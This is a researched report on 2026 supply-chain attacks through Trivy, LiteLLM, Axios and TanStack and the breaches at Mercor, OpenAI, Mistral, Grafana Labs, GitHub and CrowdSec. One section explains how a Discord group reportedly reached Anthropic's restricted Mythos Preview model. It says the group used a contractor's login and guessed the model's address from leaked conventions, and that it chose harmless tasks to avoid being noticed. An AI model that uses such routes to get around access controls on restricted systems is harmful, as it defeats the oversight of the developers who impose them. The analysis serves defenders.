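The download counts differ mainly because they cover periods of different lengths. Hnyk's figures work out at about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780. PyPI imposed the quarantine, which is a good reason to prefer its figure for the period. It also states that the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which cannot be right if it had quarantined the packages after 40 minutes. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two timelines.

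Users checking whether they installed a malicious version are safest checking the longest period. LiteLLM tells users to examine everything from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by which time its staff and PyPI had deleted the packages. None of the download counts measures the number of victims, because one company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times in a day and some downloaded copies never run.

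### The stolen files surface

Criminals began using the stolen credentials within weeks. On 15 April a ransomware group called Vect began publishing victims' names along with data. Trend Micro attributes the data to credentials stolen by TeamPCP. TeamPCP claimed to be working with Vect, but Trend Micro could not verify this.

The FBI's 2 July alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), lists Trivy, LiteLLM, Telnyx and KICS, a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx, among the tools that the group altered. It advises affected organisations to treat stolen credentials as a "persistent risk", because criminals linked to TeamPCP are likely to use them long after the original theft. The FBI also recommends rotating every publishing token, cloud credential and build-pipeline secret that the attackers could have accessed, and waiting a minimum time, such as seven days, before installing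 newly published packages. A seven-day wait would have kept out both LiteLLM releases.

On 11 August CloudSEK announced that it had obtained files taken in the attacks and published its findings. Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, did the same a day later. Two more counts followed that month. SOCRadar, another threat-intelligence company, analysed the dates on the organisations' records. The Australian Federal Police then gave an estimate for the group's malware at a press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

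| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Hudson Rock | Files in the archive |
| 118,829 | Hudson Rock | Captures from build machines that it could trace to a company |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Company web domains behind those captures |
| More than 2,500 | CloudSEK (2026) | Organisations that the theft may have affected |
| 2,188 | SOCRadar, cited by Cardiet | Organisation records with dates |
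| More than 1,000 | Australian Federal Police | Organisations "potentially compromised" |

CloudSEK's press release described the roughly 434,000 items as software pipelines, and news reports repeated this. For example, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) refers to hundreds of thousands of pipelines. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that the number is a count of captured files and separate transfers of stolen data. A single pipeline that runs many times a day could have produced hundreds of these items.

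Most of the theft happened earlier, through Trivy, although the press tended to call this the LiteLLM breach. In SOCRadar's analysis, 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95%) had files dating from before the malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March. The other 103 appear only on the day of those releases. The earliest file dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers redirected Trivy's add-ons. A company that searched its logs only for LiteLLM and found nothing could still have lost credentials through Trivy five days earlier.

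The estimates of 2,100 to 2,500 organisations are reassuringly close, but they do not independently confirm each other, because the researchers appear to have studied much the same files. The true number of organisations that lost credentials could well be higher. GitGuardian (2026), which makes software for finding leaked credentials, notes that many of the files contain no email address, domain or machine name. Nobody can identify the owners of those credentials or warn them, and a company that does not appear in CloudSEK's public search tool may still have lost credentials.

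The police figure of more than 1,000 victims is lower, and the police have not explained how they reached it. Commander Graeme Marshall of the Australian Federal Police expected to find more victims as officers worked through the data they had seized, so the figure is better read as a minimum than as a conflicting estimate. The police also put the theft at more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Hudson Rock's archive is smaller, at 153 gigabytes, but it is compressed, and the police may have included other attacks by the same group.

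### Exposed organisations and breached ones

An organisation's credentials can be in the archive without anyone having used them. CloudSEK separates three levels of evidence. An organisation is *exposed* if it had a connection to one of the malicious tools. *Probable compromise* means the malicious code ran or read credentials, but nobody has confirmed that an attacker used them. *Confirmed compromise* requires verified evidence, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen credential.

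CloudSEK labels its matches high or medium confidence based on how sure it is of who owned a file, not how likely a breach was. It identifies the owner once from details of the build machine and again from the file's contents, and withholds the match if the two results differ. This is a sensible way to avoid naming the wrong company, but it doesn't show what happened to the credentials afterwards. CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether any of the organisations it named had disputed the finding.

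Vectra AI, the security company where Cardiet works, is in the dataset. The company says a malicious Trivy add-on ran in a few of its pipelines on 19 and 20 March and exposed some technical details, along with credentials that were each valid for a single job. Vectra found the problem itself and replaced the relevant credentials within hours. If this account is right, Vectra counts as an exposed organisation, but the attackers gained almost nothing they could use later.

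Far fewer organisations have confirmed a breach. Checkmarx reported that attackers used credentials obtained through Trivy to get into its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud service. The intruders took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from that account. Mercor, a contractor to AI developers, attributed a breach to the malicious LiteLLM releases.

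These cases show that attackers could do serious damage with the stolen credentials, but too few cases have been publicly confirmed to show how often they did. Many companies keep breaches quiet, and police declined to name the victims they had identified. An intruder who logs in with a valid credential may also leave nothing suspicious in the records. There is good evidence that more than 2,000 organisations were exposed, but the number that suffered a later intrusion is unknown.

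### Arrests, and credentials that still worked

On 27 August, police in Perth, Western Australia, announced charges against two men aged 21 and 23. They face 14 charges between them, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). The charges against the younger man include unauthorised modification of data, dealing with the proceeds of crime and refusing to hand over device passwords. Police allege that both men were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received payment in cryptocurrency. An FBI official called the younger man the group's alleged leader, but Marshall said only that both men were alleged members. A court has yet to test these allegations.

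The investigations that led to the arrests began in April, after security companies reported the malicious code. Police took about 100 terabytes of data from one address, and the FBI is investigating other people in several countries. Marshall estimated that victims worldwide had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs.

Seizing the group's computers does not cancel the credentials it had already copied or passed on. How far they have spread is unclear. Alon Gal of Hudson Rock said in August that the archive was not circulating widely, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the same week that terabytes of credentials were circulating online. SOCRadar saw a broker on the messaging service Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from the attacks, and believed the offer came from a single seller.

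One organisation told Beaumont that it had rotated everything. Its published policy allowed researchers to test credentials, so in August he tried the ones in the archive, which the attackers had copied in March, and they still worked. Cardiet reports this from a social media post, and a single unnamed organisation can't show how common the problem is.

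## Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026: a contractor's leak helps outsiders find a restricted model

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In late March 2026, an intruder got into its systems through the malicious LiteLLM releases. On 7 April, a few people in a private chat group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. According to press accounts, they found the model partly by using information from the Mercor leak.

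The evidence for the first step, from LiteLLM to Mercor, is fairly strong, but the evidence for the second, from Mercor to Mythos Preview, comes almost entirely from one news report.

### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor confirmed the breach around 1 April and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor was the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats.

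On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had finished an investigation with the security firms Mandiant and Latacora. *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor's letter to the people whose information the intruder took, dates the intrusion to between 24 and 30 March. The LiteLLM malware let the intruder into some of Mercor's systems, and the intruder downloaded data from them. The letter calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, probably a confusion with Trivy, but the public update makes clear that Mercor means the malicious LiteLLM versions.

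The intruder probably could not have breached Mercor without the LiteLLM releases. The intruder's access began on the day those releases appeared, and Mercor reports no other way in. The public account is Mercor's own summary, and a breached company has some reason to blame an attack that hit thousands of others, but outside investigators worked on the case. Mercor has not disclosed which credentials the malware took or what they gave access to.

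Mercor also says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for most of a week. That access ended on 30 March, the same day an extortion group advertised the stolen data, so Mercor may have learned of the theft from the group. It has not explained what alerted it.

### What the extortionists claimed

The extortion group Lapsus$, which is known for tricking people out of their login details, put more than 4 terabytes of data up for auction. According to SecurityWeek, the group said the data included source code, user credentials, keys, video interviews and data from the private network that connected Mercor's systems.

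Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that acts for plaintiffs, gives a breakdown from one of the lawsuits against Mercor:

| Material | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code and internal systems data | About 939 gigabytes |
| Candidate records, including Social Security numbers | About 211 gigabytes |

The complaint took these figures from press reports, which took them from Lapsus$, so they have less support than they appear to. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributes the 4-terabyte total to Mercor, but Mercor's published findings contain no total. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported a smaller claim of hundreds of gigabytes.

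Lapsus$ published samples. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists what appeared to be internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. If the samples are genuine, Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's internal data, but they are too few to show that it had 4 terabytes.

It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. TeamPCP planted the malware, and researchers at the security firm Wiz said TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. TeamPCP may have broken into Mercor and given the data to Lapsus$, or it may have given Lapsus$ credentials to break in with. Mercor refers only to an "unauthorized actor".

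The claims about personal data are compatible with Mercor's findings. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleged that the breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people. Mercor says the breach affected "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and 40,000 would be about 0.8% of them. The claim about source code remains open because Mercor's June update does not mention it.

### Why a data contractor knows so much about rival developers

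An AI developer can't buy good training data without explaining what it wants. Suppose a developer asks Mercor for 500 difficult questions about contract law, each with a reference answer and a marking scheme. The order reveals that the developer wants its next model to improve at contract law, and the marking scheme reveals what it counts as a good answer, down to how many marks a wrong citation loses. If the developer explains why it rejected the first batch, it also reveals where its current model is weak. A competitor who saw a few dozen orders like this would have a fairly accurate idea of the developer's plans.

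The Mercor breach may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies, according to an article in The Next Web that draws on reporting by Wired. The article argues that these are worth more than the datasets, because a competitor can replicate a dataset more easily than the method behind it.

Contractors also learn about a developer's systems. People who grade answers from an unreleased model need an account, a web page to work on and instructions for using it, and they may see internal names for models and tools. None of this is very secret, since thousands of temporary workers may need it, but it would help someone planning a break-in.

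Mercor held such information about several competitors at once. According to documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) supplied about 91% of its $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its top customers. Developers share contractors partly because few companies can find thousands of specialists at short notice. They also share specialist testers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that one misconfiguration at Irregular, an evaluation firm, affected tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

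Mercor says the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers run the work on their own platforms. An intruder in Mercor's systems could not have copied files that were stored only on those platforms. But this covers only "many" customers, and details of a platform can also appear in files stored elsewhere. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes lawsuits alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and that the breach exposed screenshots from them. If Mercor took screenshots while contractors worked on a customer's platform, the images could show the platform's internal pages even if the platform itself was not breached. Mercor has denied the allegations and called them speculative, and nobody has said publicly which files contained the details about Anthropic.

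### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta reacted most strongly. By early April it had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and it later ended the relationship as part of a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Google was reportedly assessing its exposure, and Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April.

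In June, Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. That can't be true if Meta counts as a frontier lab, but it may well be true of the other large customers. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and reported that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at $20 billion, twice its valuation of the previous October. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than for the whole of 2025, although almost half of those six months came before the breach.

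Because of the breach, Mercor lost one very large customer and faced at least seven proposed class actions, but it kept growing. Developers that stayed may have been satisfied by the findings Mercor shared privately with each of them. They may also have had nowhere else to get the same work done. Leaving would not have recovered anything the intruder had already copied, though it would have limited what a later breach at Mercor could expose.

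### The reported use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days after Lapsus$ advertised the Mercor data. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and could write working attacks on them. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave it to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to around 40 other organisations. The aim was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Later that month, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

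On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person who feared reprisal. The forum was a Discord channel whose members collected information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026).

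Other outlets' summaries of Bloomberg's report mostly agree that the group used the access of a member who worked for a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, and that it guessed where the model was using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, adds that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch.

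Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond that environment. It did not confirm that the access had happened, name the vendor or mention Mercor.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating reported access through a vendor environment | Anthropic |
| There was no sign of activity beyond that environment | Anthropic |
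| The group could use Mythos Preview | Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Access began on 7 April | Bloomberg's source and documents |
| A member's work for a contractor provided the access | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Information from the Mercor leak helped to locate the model | Bloomberg's reporting |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |

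The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, because it would be hard to fake the behaviour of a model that few people could use, but it doesn't show how the group got in. The source also said that the group had avoided hacking and had given the model harmless tasks such as building simple websites, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice. The source feared reprisal, and so had a reason to make the group sound harmless. Still, no one has publicly linked the group to an attack.

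Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the available sources are Bloomberg's account and the many articles that retell it.

### Where the accounts disagree

Some of the retellings contradict Bloomberg, and each other:

- **When the access began.** Bloomberg gives the day of the announcement. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) puts it "just days after" the limited release. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, puts both the model's debut and the access in February, which is wrong.
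- **How many attempts it took.** Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, describes many attempts after the model's debut before the group succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with access on the first day, unless all the attempts took place within hours.
- **Whose access the group used.** SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) refers to the credentials of one forum member. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) refers to shared accounts and keys belonging to vendors that test security. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* has the worker opening the model to colleagues.
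- **How the group knew where to look.** The Next Web's article on Mythos credits familiarity with Anthropic's conventions and never mentions Mercor. Most of the others name the Mercor leak.

Bloomberg's date is the safest, since Bloomberg had documents and the other outlets were working from its report. Agreement among those outlets therefore adds no support. The same applies to their mentions of Mercor if they all took that detail from Bloomberg.

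The last two disagreements affect what Anthropic and its vendor needed to fix. If the group used one worker's login, closing that account might have been enough. If it used keys shared by staff at several vendors, Anthropic would have had to replace all of those keys, and it might never learn who had used them.

### Did the Mercor leak make the difference?

Tom's Hardware states without qualification that a breach at LiteLLM caused the breach at Mercor, which in turn caused the one at Anthropic. Its account is not a reliable guide to the whole chain, because it blames LiteLLM's breach on fake security credentials from one of LiteLLM's suppliers, whereas LiteLLM and PyPI trace it to the exposure through Trivy.

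The leak plausibly mattered a great deal. According to secondhand reports of Bloomberg's account, the group combined the contractor's access with the leaked details. If the members had already known how Anthropic arranged its models, they would not have needed the Mercor material, and their source would have had little reason to mention it. The timing also fits. The group reportedly found the model on the day Anthropic announced it, which suggests they already had the relevant knowledge, and Lapsus$ had started advertising the Mercor data only eight days earlier.

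But the Mercor leak was a necessary link only if it supplied something the group couldn't have found elsewhere, and the group had at least three other possible sources. The member who worked for the contractor may have seen on the job where other Anthropic models were located. The whole group collected information about unreleased models as a hobby, so it may have already known Anthropic's conventions, which is how The Next Web explains the guess. Anthropic had also left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the launch, which is how Fortune learned of the model. Nobody has shown that any of these sources contained what the group needed, but they make it hard to say that only the Mercor leak could have supplied it.

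The contractor's access seems to have been harder to replace than the leaked information. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the Mercor information as publicly available by then. If so, many people could have worked out where the model was, but the only group known to have used it without permission included someone with a contractor's login. The description may be too strong, since Lapsus$ was trying to sell the data and had published only samples. Even so, reports that the group used a member's credentials suggest that the vendor environment required a login, in which case knowing the model's location would not have helped an outsider without one.

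Present evidence suggests that the leak contributed to the group's reaching Mythos Preview, but that the contractor's access was essential. That access came with a job, not from an earlier breach, so it is not strictly a link between incidents. The last step in the chain from Trivy to Mythos Preview is therefore the weakest. The February theft at Trivy was probably necessary for the breach at Mercor, but the group might well have reached Mythos Preview without either incident.

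The vendor's access logs could change this assessment. If they show that the group went straight to the model, it probably had precise information, and investigators could check whether the Mercor files contained it. A long run of failed requests would suggest that the group was searching, and that the leak at most narrowed the search. Doyle's account describes many attempts, which points towards a search, but it gives no source for that detail.

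### Leaked conventions as a security problem

Companies name and arrange their systems consistently so that their own staff can find things. An engineer who knows where last year's model is should be able to work out where this year's is, and the same consistency helps an outsider who has seen a few examples. Leaked examples may therefore reveal the location of systems that did not exist when the leak happened. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after the Mercor theft, for instance, but outsiders reportedly still found it using the old information.

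Revoking keys doesn't help when the leaked information is a company's convention for naming or locating its systems. The company would have to rename or move them, then keep the new names or locations from leaking through the same contractors. Few companies would do this after every breach at a supplier. Cloudflare came close when it treated stolen documents about its network as dangerous in themselves, but it knew what the intruder had read because the documents came from its own systems.

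Anthropic was in a worse position on 7 April. Mercor had confirmed its breach only about a week before and did not finish its investigation until late June. Mercor says it was in regular contact with its customers throughout, so Anthropic may have had early warnings, but it probably lacked a complete list of what the intruder took. Anthropic could have assumed the worst and placed the new model somewhere outsiders could not predict from its old conventions. This would have taken little effort for a model with no existing users and might have made their guess fail, but it would not have been a good defence to rely on.

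### Why a hidden address is no substitute for an access check

Everyone who uses a system has to know its address, so the address ends up in browser histories, server logs, instructions, screenshots and support tickets. People rarely guard addresses as carefully as passwords, and a company can't withdraw an address from one person without changing it for everyone.

If a model's address follows a convention that leaves a thousand possibilities, an outsider can find the model by trying at most a thousand addresses. A long random address would be impractical to guess, but it could still leak in other ways, so it would only delay discovery.

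The system needs to check who is making a request and whether that person may use this particular model. Security engineers call the first check *authentication* and the second *authorisation*. In the earlier invented example, Brightmark is a contractor for the developer Halden, and one of its employees has an account for grading Halden's current model. Halden then adds an unreleased model to the same vendor environment and tells only its security testers where to find it. If the environment checks only for a valid Brightmark account, the employee can use the new model once she learns or guesses its address. If it also checks her account against a list of people approved for that model, it will refuse her access, even if Halden has published the address.

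The reports suggest that the first check was in place for Mythos Preview and the second was missing. The group had a valid login but had to guess where the model was, and it got in when it guessed correctly. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells decoy systems for catching intruders, told SiliconANGLE more broadly that access controls "are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". That seems too pessimistic. A list of approved users that the server checks on every request is part of the architecture, and nothing in the reports suggests that the group got past one.

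The member's employer evaluated Anthropic's models, so the member may instead have had permission to use Mythos Preview and let friends use the account. An approval list would not have stopped that, because the account would have been on it. To prevent it, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to notice several people using one login, or tie the login to a particular device. The reported guess about the model's location makes this explanation less likely, since someone with permission would normally know the location. But it can't be ruled out while the vendor's controls remain undisclosed.

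David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Having that many users probably did make a leak more likely, but it doesn't explain this one, because the group reportedly got in through a contractor's environment rather than a Glasswing partner. Lindner also said that China must already have the model if a random Discord group could get it. He offered no evidence for that, and a group with a member inside one of Anthropic's contractors was hardly random. But a government could also try to recruit such a person, and would have a stronger motive than curiosity.

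## Axios and TanStack, spring 2026: when hardening is still being rolled out

On 31 March 2026, the day after the intruder lost access to Mercor's systems, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Six weeks later, malicious versions of TanStack, a collection of tools for building web interfaces, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun installing settings that would have blocked the TanStack malware, but the two infected devices had not yet received them.

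### What the Axios attack reached at OpenAI

Developers download Axios more than 100 million times a week. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

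The OpenAI job that ran one of these versions was part of the process for signing Mac apps and, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, which was more cautious than LastPass had been with its stolen storage key.

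OpenAI blamed two settings. The job requested a piece of automation by a movable label instead of a fixed fingerprint, the same practice that exposed many of Trivy's users. It also had no *minimum release age*, an installer setting that makes new packages wait before they can be installed. The FBI later recommended a similar waiting period.

### What a signing certificate does

A *code-signing certificate* lets a computer check who made a piece of software. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the app's contents, and the certificate ties that key to the developer's name. If anyone alters the app afterwards, the signature no longer matches. But anyone who steals the key can sign their own program and make it look like the developer's. Apple adds a second check called *notarization*, in which the developer submits each app to Apple for approval.

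Revoking a certificate is disruptive because all the genuine copies are signed with it too. Once OpenAI revoked its certificate, macOS would block new downloads and launches of the old apps. OpenAI therefore first arranged with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, so that Macs would block a newly forged app unless the user overrode the protection. It then gave users four weeks, until 8 May, to update before it revoked the certificate. This provided most of the protection immediately while delaying most of the disruption, which is rarely possible with an ordinary access token.

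Some users seem to have missed the notice. In the Apple developer forum thread *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a user describes finding Codex in the bin, and an Apple support engineer replies with a link to OpenAI's Axios statement. OpenAI also told businesses that allow only approved Mac apps to update any rule that identified its apps by the certificate's fingerprint.

### How attackers used TanStack's own pipeline

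On 11 May, three days after OpenAI's deadline, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's post-mortem, reports that an attacker had proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code on 10 May. A weakness in the project's automation let the attacker use the proposal to plant files that the release pipeline later loaded. The malicious code then obtained publishing tokens from the pipeline, as a genuine release would.

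TanStack already had a defence that LiteLLM had lacked in March, a pipeline that obtained short-lived publishing tokens when it needed them. The attackers never stole an npm token from the project. Short-lived tokens are good protection against an attacker who copies a credential and uses it days later, but they are much less useful when the attacker's code is already running inside the pipeline that requests them.

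The route also made it less useful to check where a package came from. PyPI had identified the second round of malicious Ultralytics releases because they lacked signed records from the project's pipeline. The malicious TanStack releases came from TanStack's own pipeline, so a similar check would probably not have caught them.

Outside researchers found the malicious releases within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring had not raised an alarm, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some of its tests.

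### OpenAI's unfinished rollout

According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the intruders used the two employees' infected devices to get into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, and took a limited set of credentials. OpenAI found no sign that they had taken other information, reached customer data or used the stolen credentials.

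The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. The statement is unclear about whether the intruders copied them, but OpenAI replaced them all. It also rotated every credential in the affected repositories, ended the employees' sessions and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases | 31 March | 11 May |
| Where the malware ran | A job that signed Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
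| What it could reach | The Mac signing certificate | Some code repositories, with signing certificates inside |
| What it took | Probably not the certificate | A limited set of credentials |
| Certificates replaced | macOS | macOS, Windows, iOS and Android |
| Deadline for Mac users to update | 8 May | 12 June |

Mac users had to update twice in just over a month. The Mac certificate exposed in May was apparently the replacement OpenAI had issued for the one exposed in March.

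After the Axios attack, OpenAI sped up its work on stronger safeguards for credentials in its build pipeline, installer settings such as a minimum release age, and software to check the origin of new packages. It was still introducing these protections in phases when the TanStack attack came. OpenAI said that the two devices lacked the updated settings, and that those settings would have stopped them from downloading the malicious package. This is credible because researchers found the malicious releases within 20 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out.

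OpenAI has not said how many devices had the settings by 11 May, so it is harder to judge whether six weeks was too slow. Companies have good reasons to introduce such changes gradually. A faulty setting can stop every developer from installing anything, and a waiting period holds back urgent security fixes unless someone makes exceptions. Still, a minimum release age is a small change on each machine, and OpenAI had just named its absence as one cause of an incident.

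OpenAI's two incidents are a case of *repeated weakness* because in both, an OpenAI machine accepted a package version too new for anyone to have checked. The attackers were different, and there is no sign that the TanStack attackers used anything taken through Axios. They didn't need to, because they infected anyone who installed the compromised packages.

### How Mini Shai-Hulud spread

Researchers named the May campaign Mini Shai-Hulud after an earlier worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself. LiteLLM, citing the security company Aikido, reports that more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages had malicious versions.

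When the malware reached a developer's machine, it searched for publishing tokens and other credentials, identified the other packages that developer maintained, and tried to publish infected versions of them. Some of the developers who then installed those versions maintained packages too. If each infected package reaches two maintainers, and each of them maintains three others, one package leads to six, then 36, then 216. Real campaigns grow less evenly, but the process doesn't need a person to choose the next target. Revoking a token stops the spread through that maintainer only if it happens before the malware uses the token to publish, which may leave just a few minutes.

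SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the TanStack attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. No one has shown that credentials stolen in March helped the group get into TanStack, and the attack as TanStack explains it didn't require them. Present evidence links the two campaigns to the same attackers, but doesn't show that the first led to the second, as the Trivy attack led to the LiteLLM attack.

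### What Mistral AI said

Mistral AI, a French model developer, publishes libraries that customers use to connect their software to its models. According to Mistral (2026), the worm led to the publication of nine malicious npm versions and one malicious Python version of these libraries, each available for roughly three hours. The npm versions did nothing because they depended on a file that didn't exist. The Python version stole credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded the library.

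Mistral traced the incident to a developer's device, reported no effect on its "global infrastructure" and closed its investigation on 14 May. It attributes the whole incident to the TanStack attack, so the incident probably wouldn't have happened without it. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that the Python release bypassed Mistral's normal pipeline, which uses short-lived tokens. The attackers probably had another credential that let them upload directly, which Mistral's advisory doesn't identify. If so, moving to short-lived tokens gave little protection while an older way of publishing still worked.

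TeamPCP then offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000, and threatened to release them for free if nobody bought them within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the group provided no samples or technical proof. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* treats the theft of all 450 as fact, but the statement it quotes from Mistral confirms less. Mistral acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe.

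This is consistent with the advisory if "global infrastructure" means the systems that run Mistral's services. But a customer who read only the advisory would not know that intruders had reached internal code. How much they copied is unconfirmed.

### Grafana Labs and GitHub within days

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, ran the malware on its build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, a minute after the attackers began publishing. No security team could have reacted in time, so only a control already in place could have helped. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company rotated the credentials it believed the malware had exposed but missed one. On 14 May someone used that credential to start copying all the company's repositories. An extortion demand followed the next day, and Grafana Labs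 refused to pay.

Cloudflare made the same mistake with four credentials in 2023, but it had almost four weeks before anyone tried them, while Grafana Labs had less than three days. Grafana Labs confirmed the breach on 16 May and suspended all its GitHub applications within four hours, whether or not it had evidence against them. It then froze non-critical code changes for more than a week. Mandiant reviewed the logs and found no evidence that anyone had altered the software that customers receive.

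The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub's breach began with the TanStack attack, which led to the compromise of a developer who worked on Nx, another widely used set of programming tools. On 18 May attackers published a malicious version of an Nx extension for a popular code editor. It was available for 18 minutes, but it infected a GitHub employee's device, and TeamPCP reportedly copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Editor extensions usually update automatically, and Raphael Silva of Aikido points out that extension stores impose no waiting period on new versions. A minimum release age for npm packages would not necessarily cover these extensions.

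The TanStack attack is clearly a necessary link for Grafana Labs, because the company traces the credential to it. The same label probably fits the path through Nx to GitHub, although the public evidence for that path is mostly short company statements.

### CrowdSec and the former employee's token

CrowdSec, a French company, makes software that detects attacks on servers and shares a list of malicious addresses among its users. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), someone copied about 170 of its private repositories on 22 May using an OAuth token from the GitHub account of an employee who had just left. The company had closed his other accounts but kept this one open so that he could finish some work. It removed his GitHub access on 25 May and discovered the theft on 16 September, when it learned that its source code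 had appeared on a forum.

On 17 September, CrowdSec (2026) said that TanStack was "very likely" the source and that no client data had leaked. A day later, as it continued to investigate, it disclosed that the files contained the email addresses of 83 users and details of 51 potential investors.

By then the token no longer existed, and it had left no trace in the logs that CrowdSec could check. CrowdSec says GitHub's support staff traced the token's history and confirmed CrowdSec's suspicion about TanStack. That is better evidence than a company's guess about its own breach, because GitHub keeps its own records. But GitHub's findings are not public, and CrowdSec has not said which package infected the laptop or when. The TanStack attack is therefore probably a necessary link.

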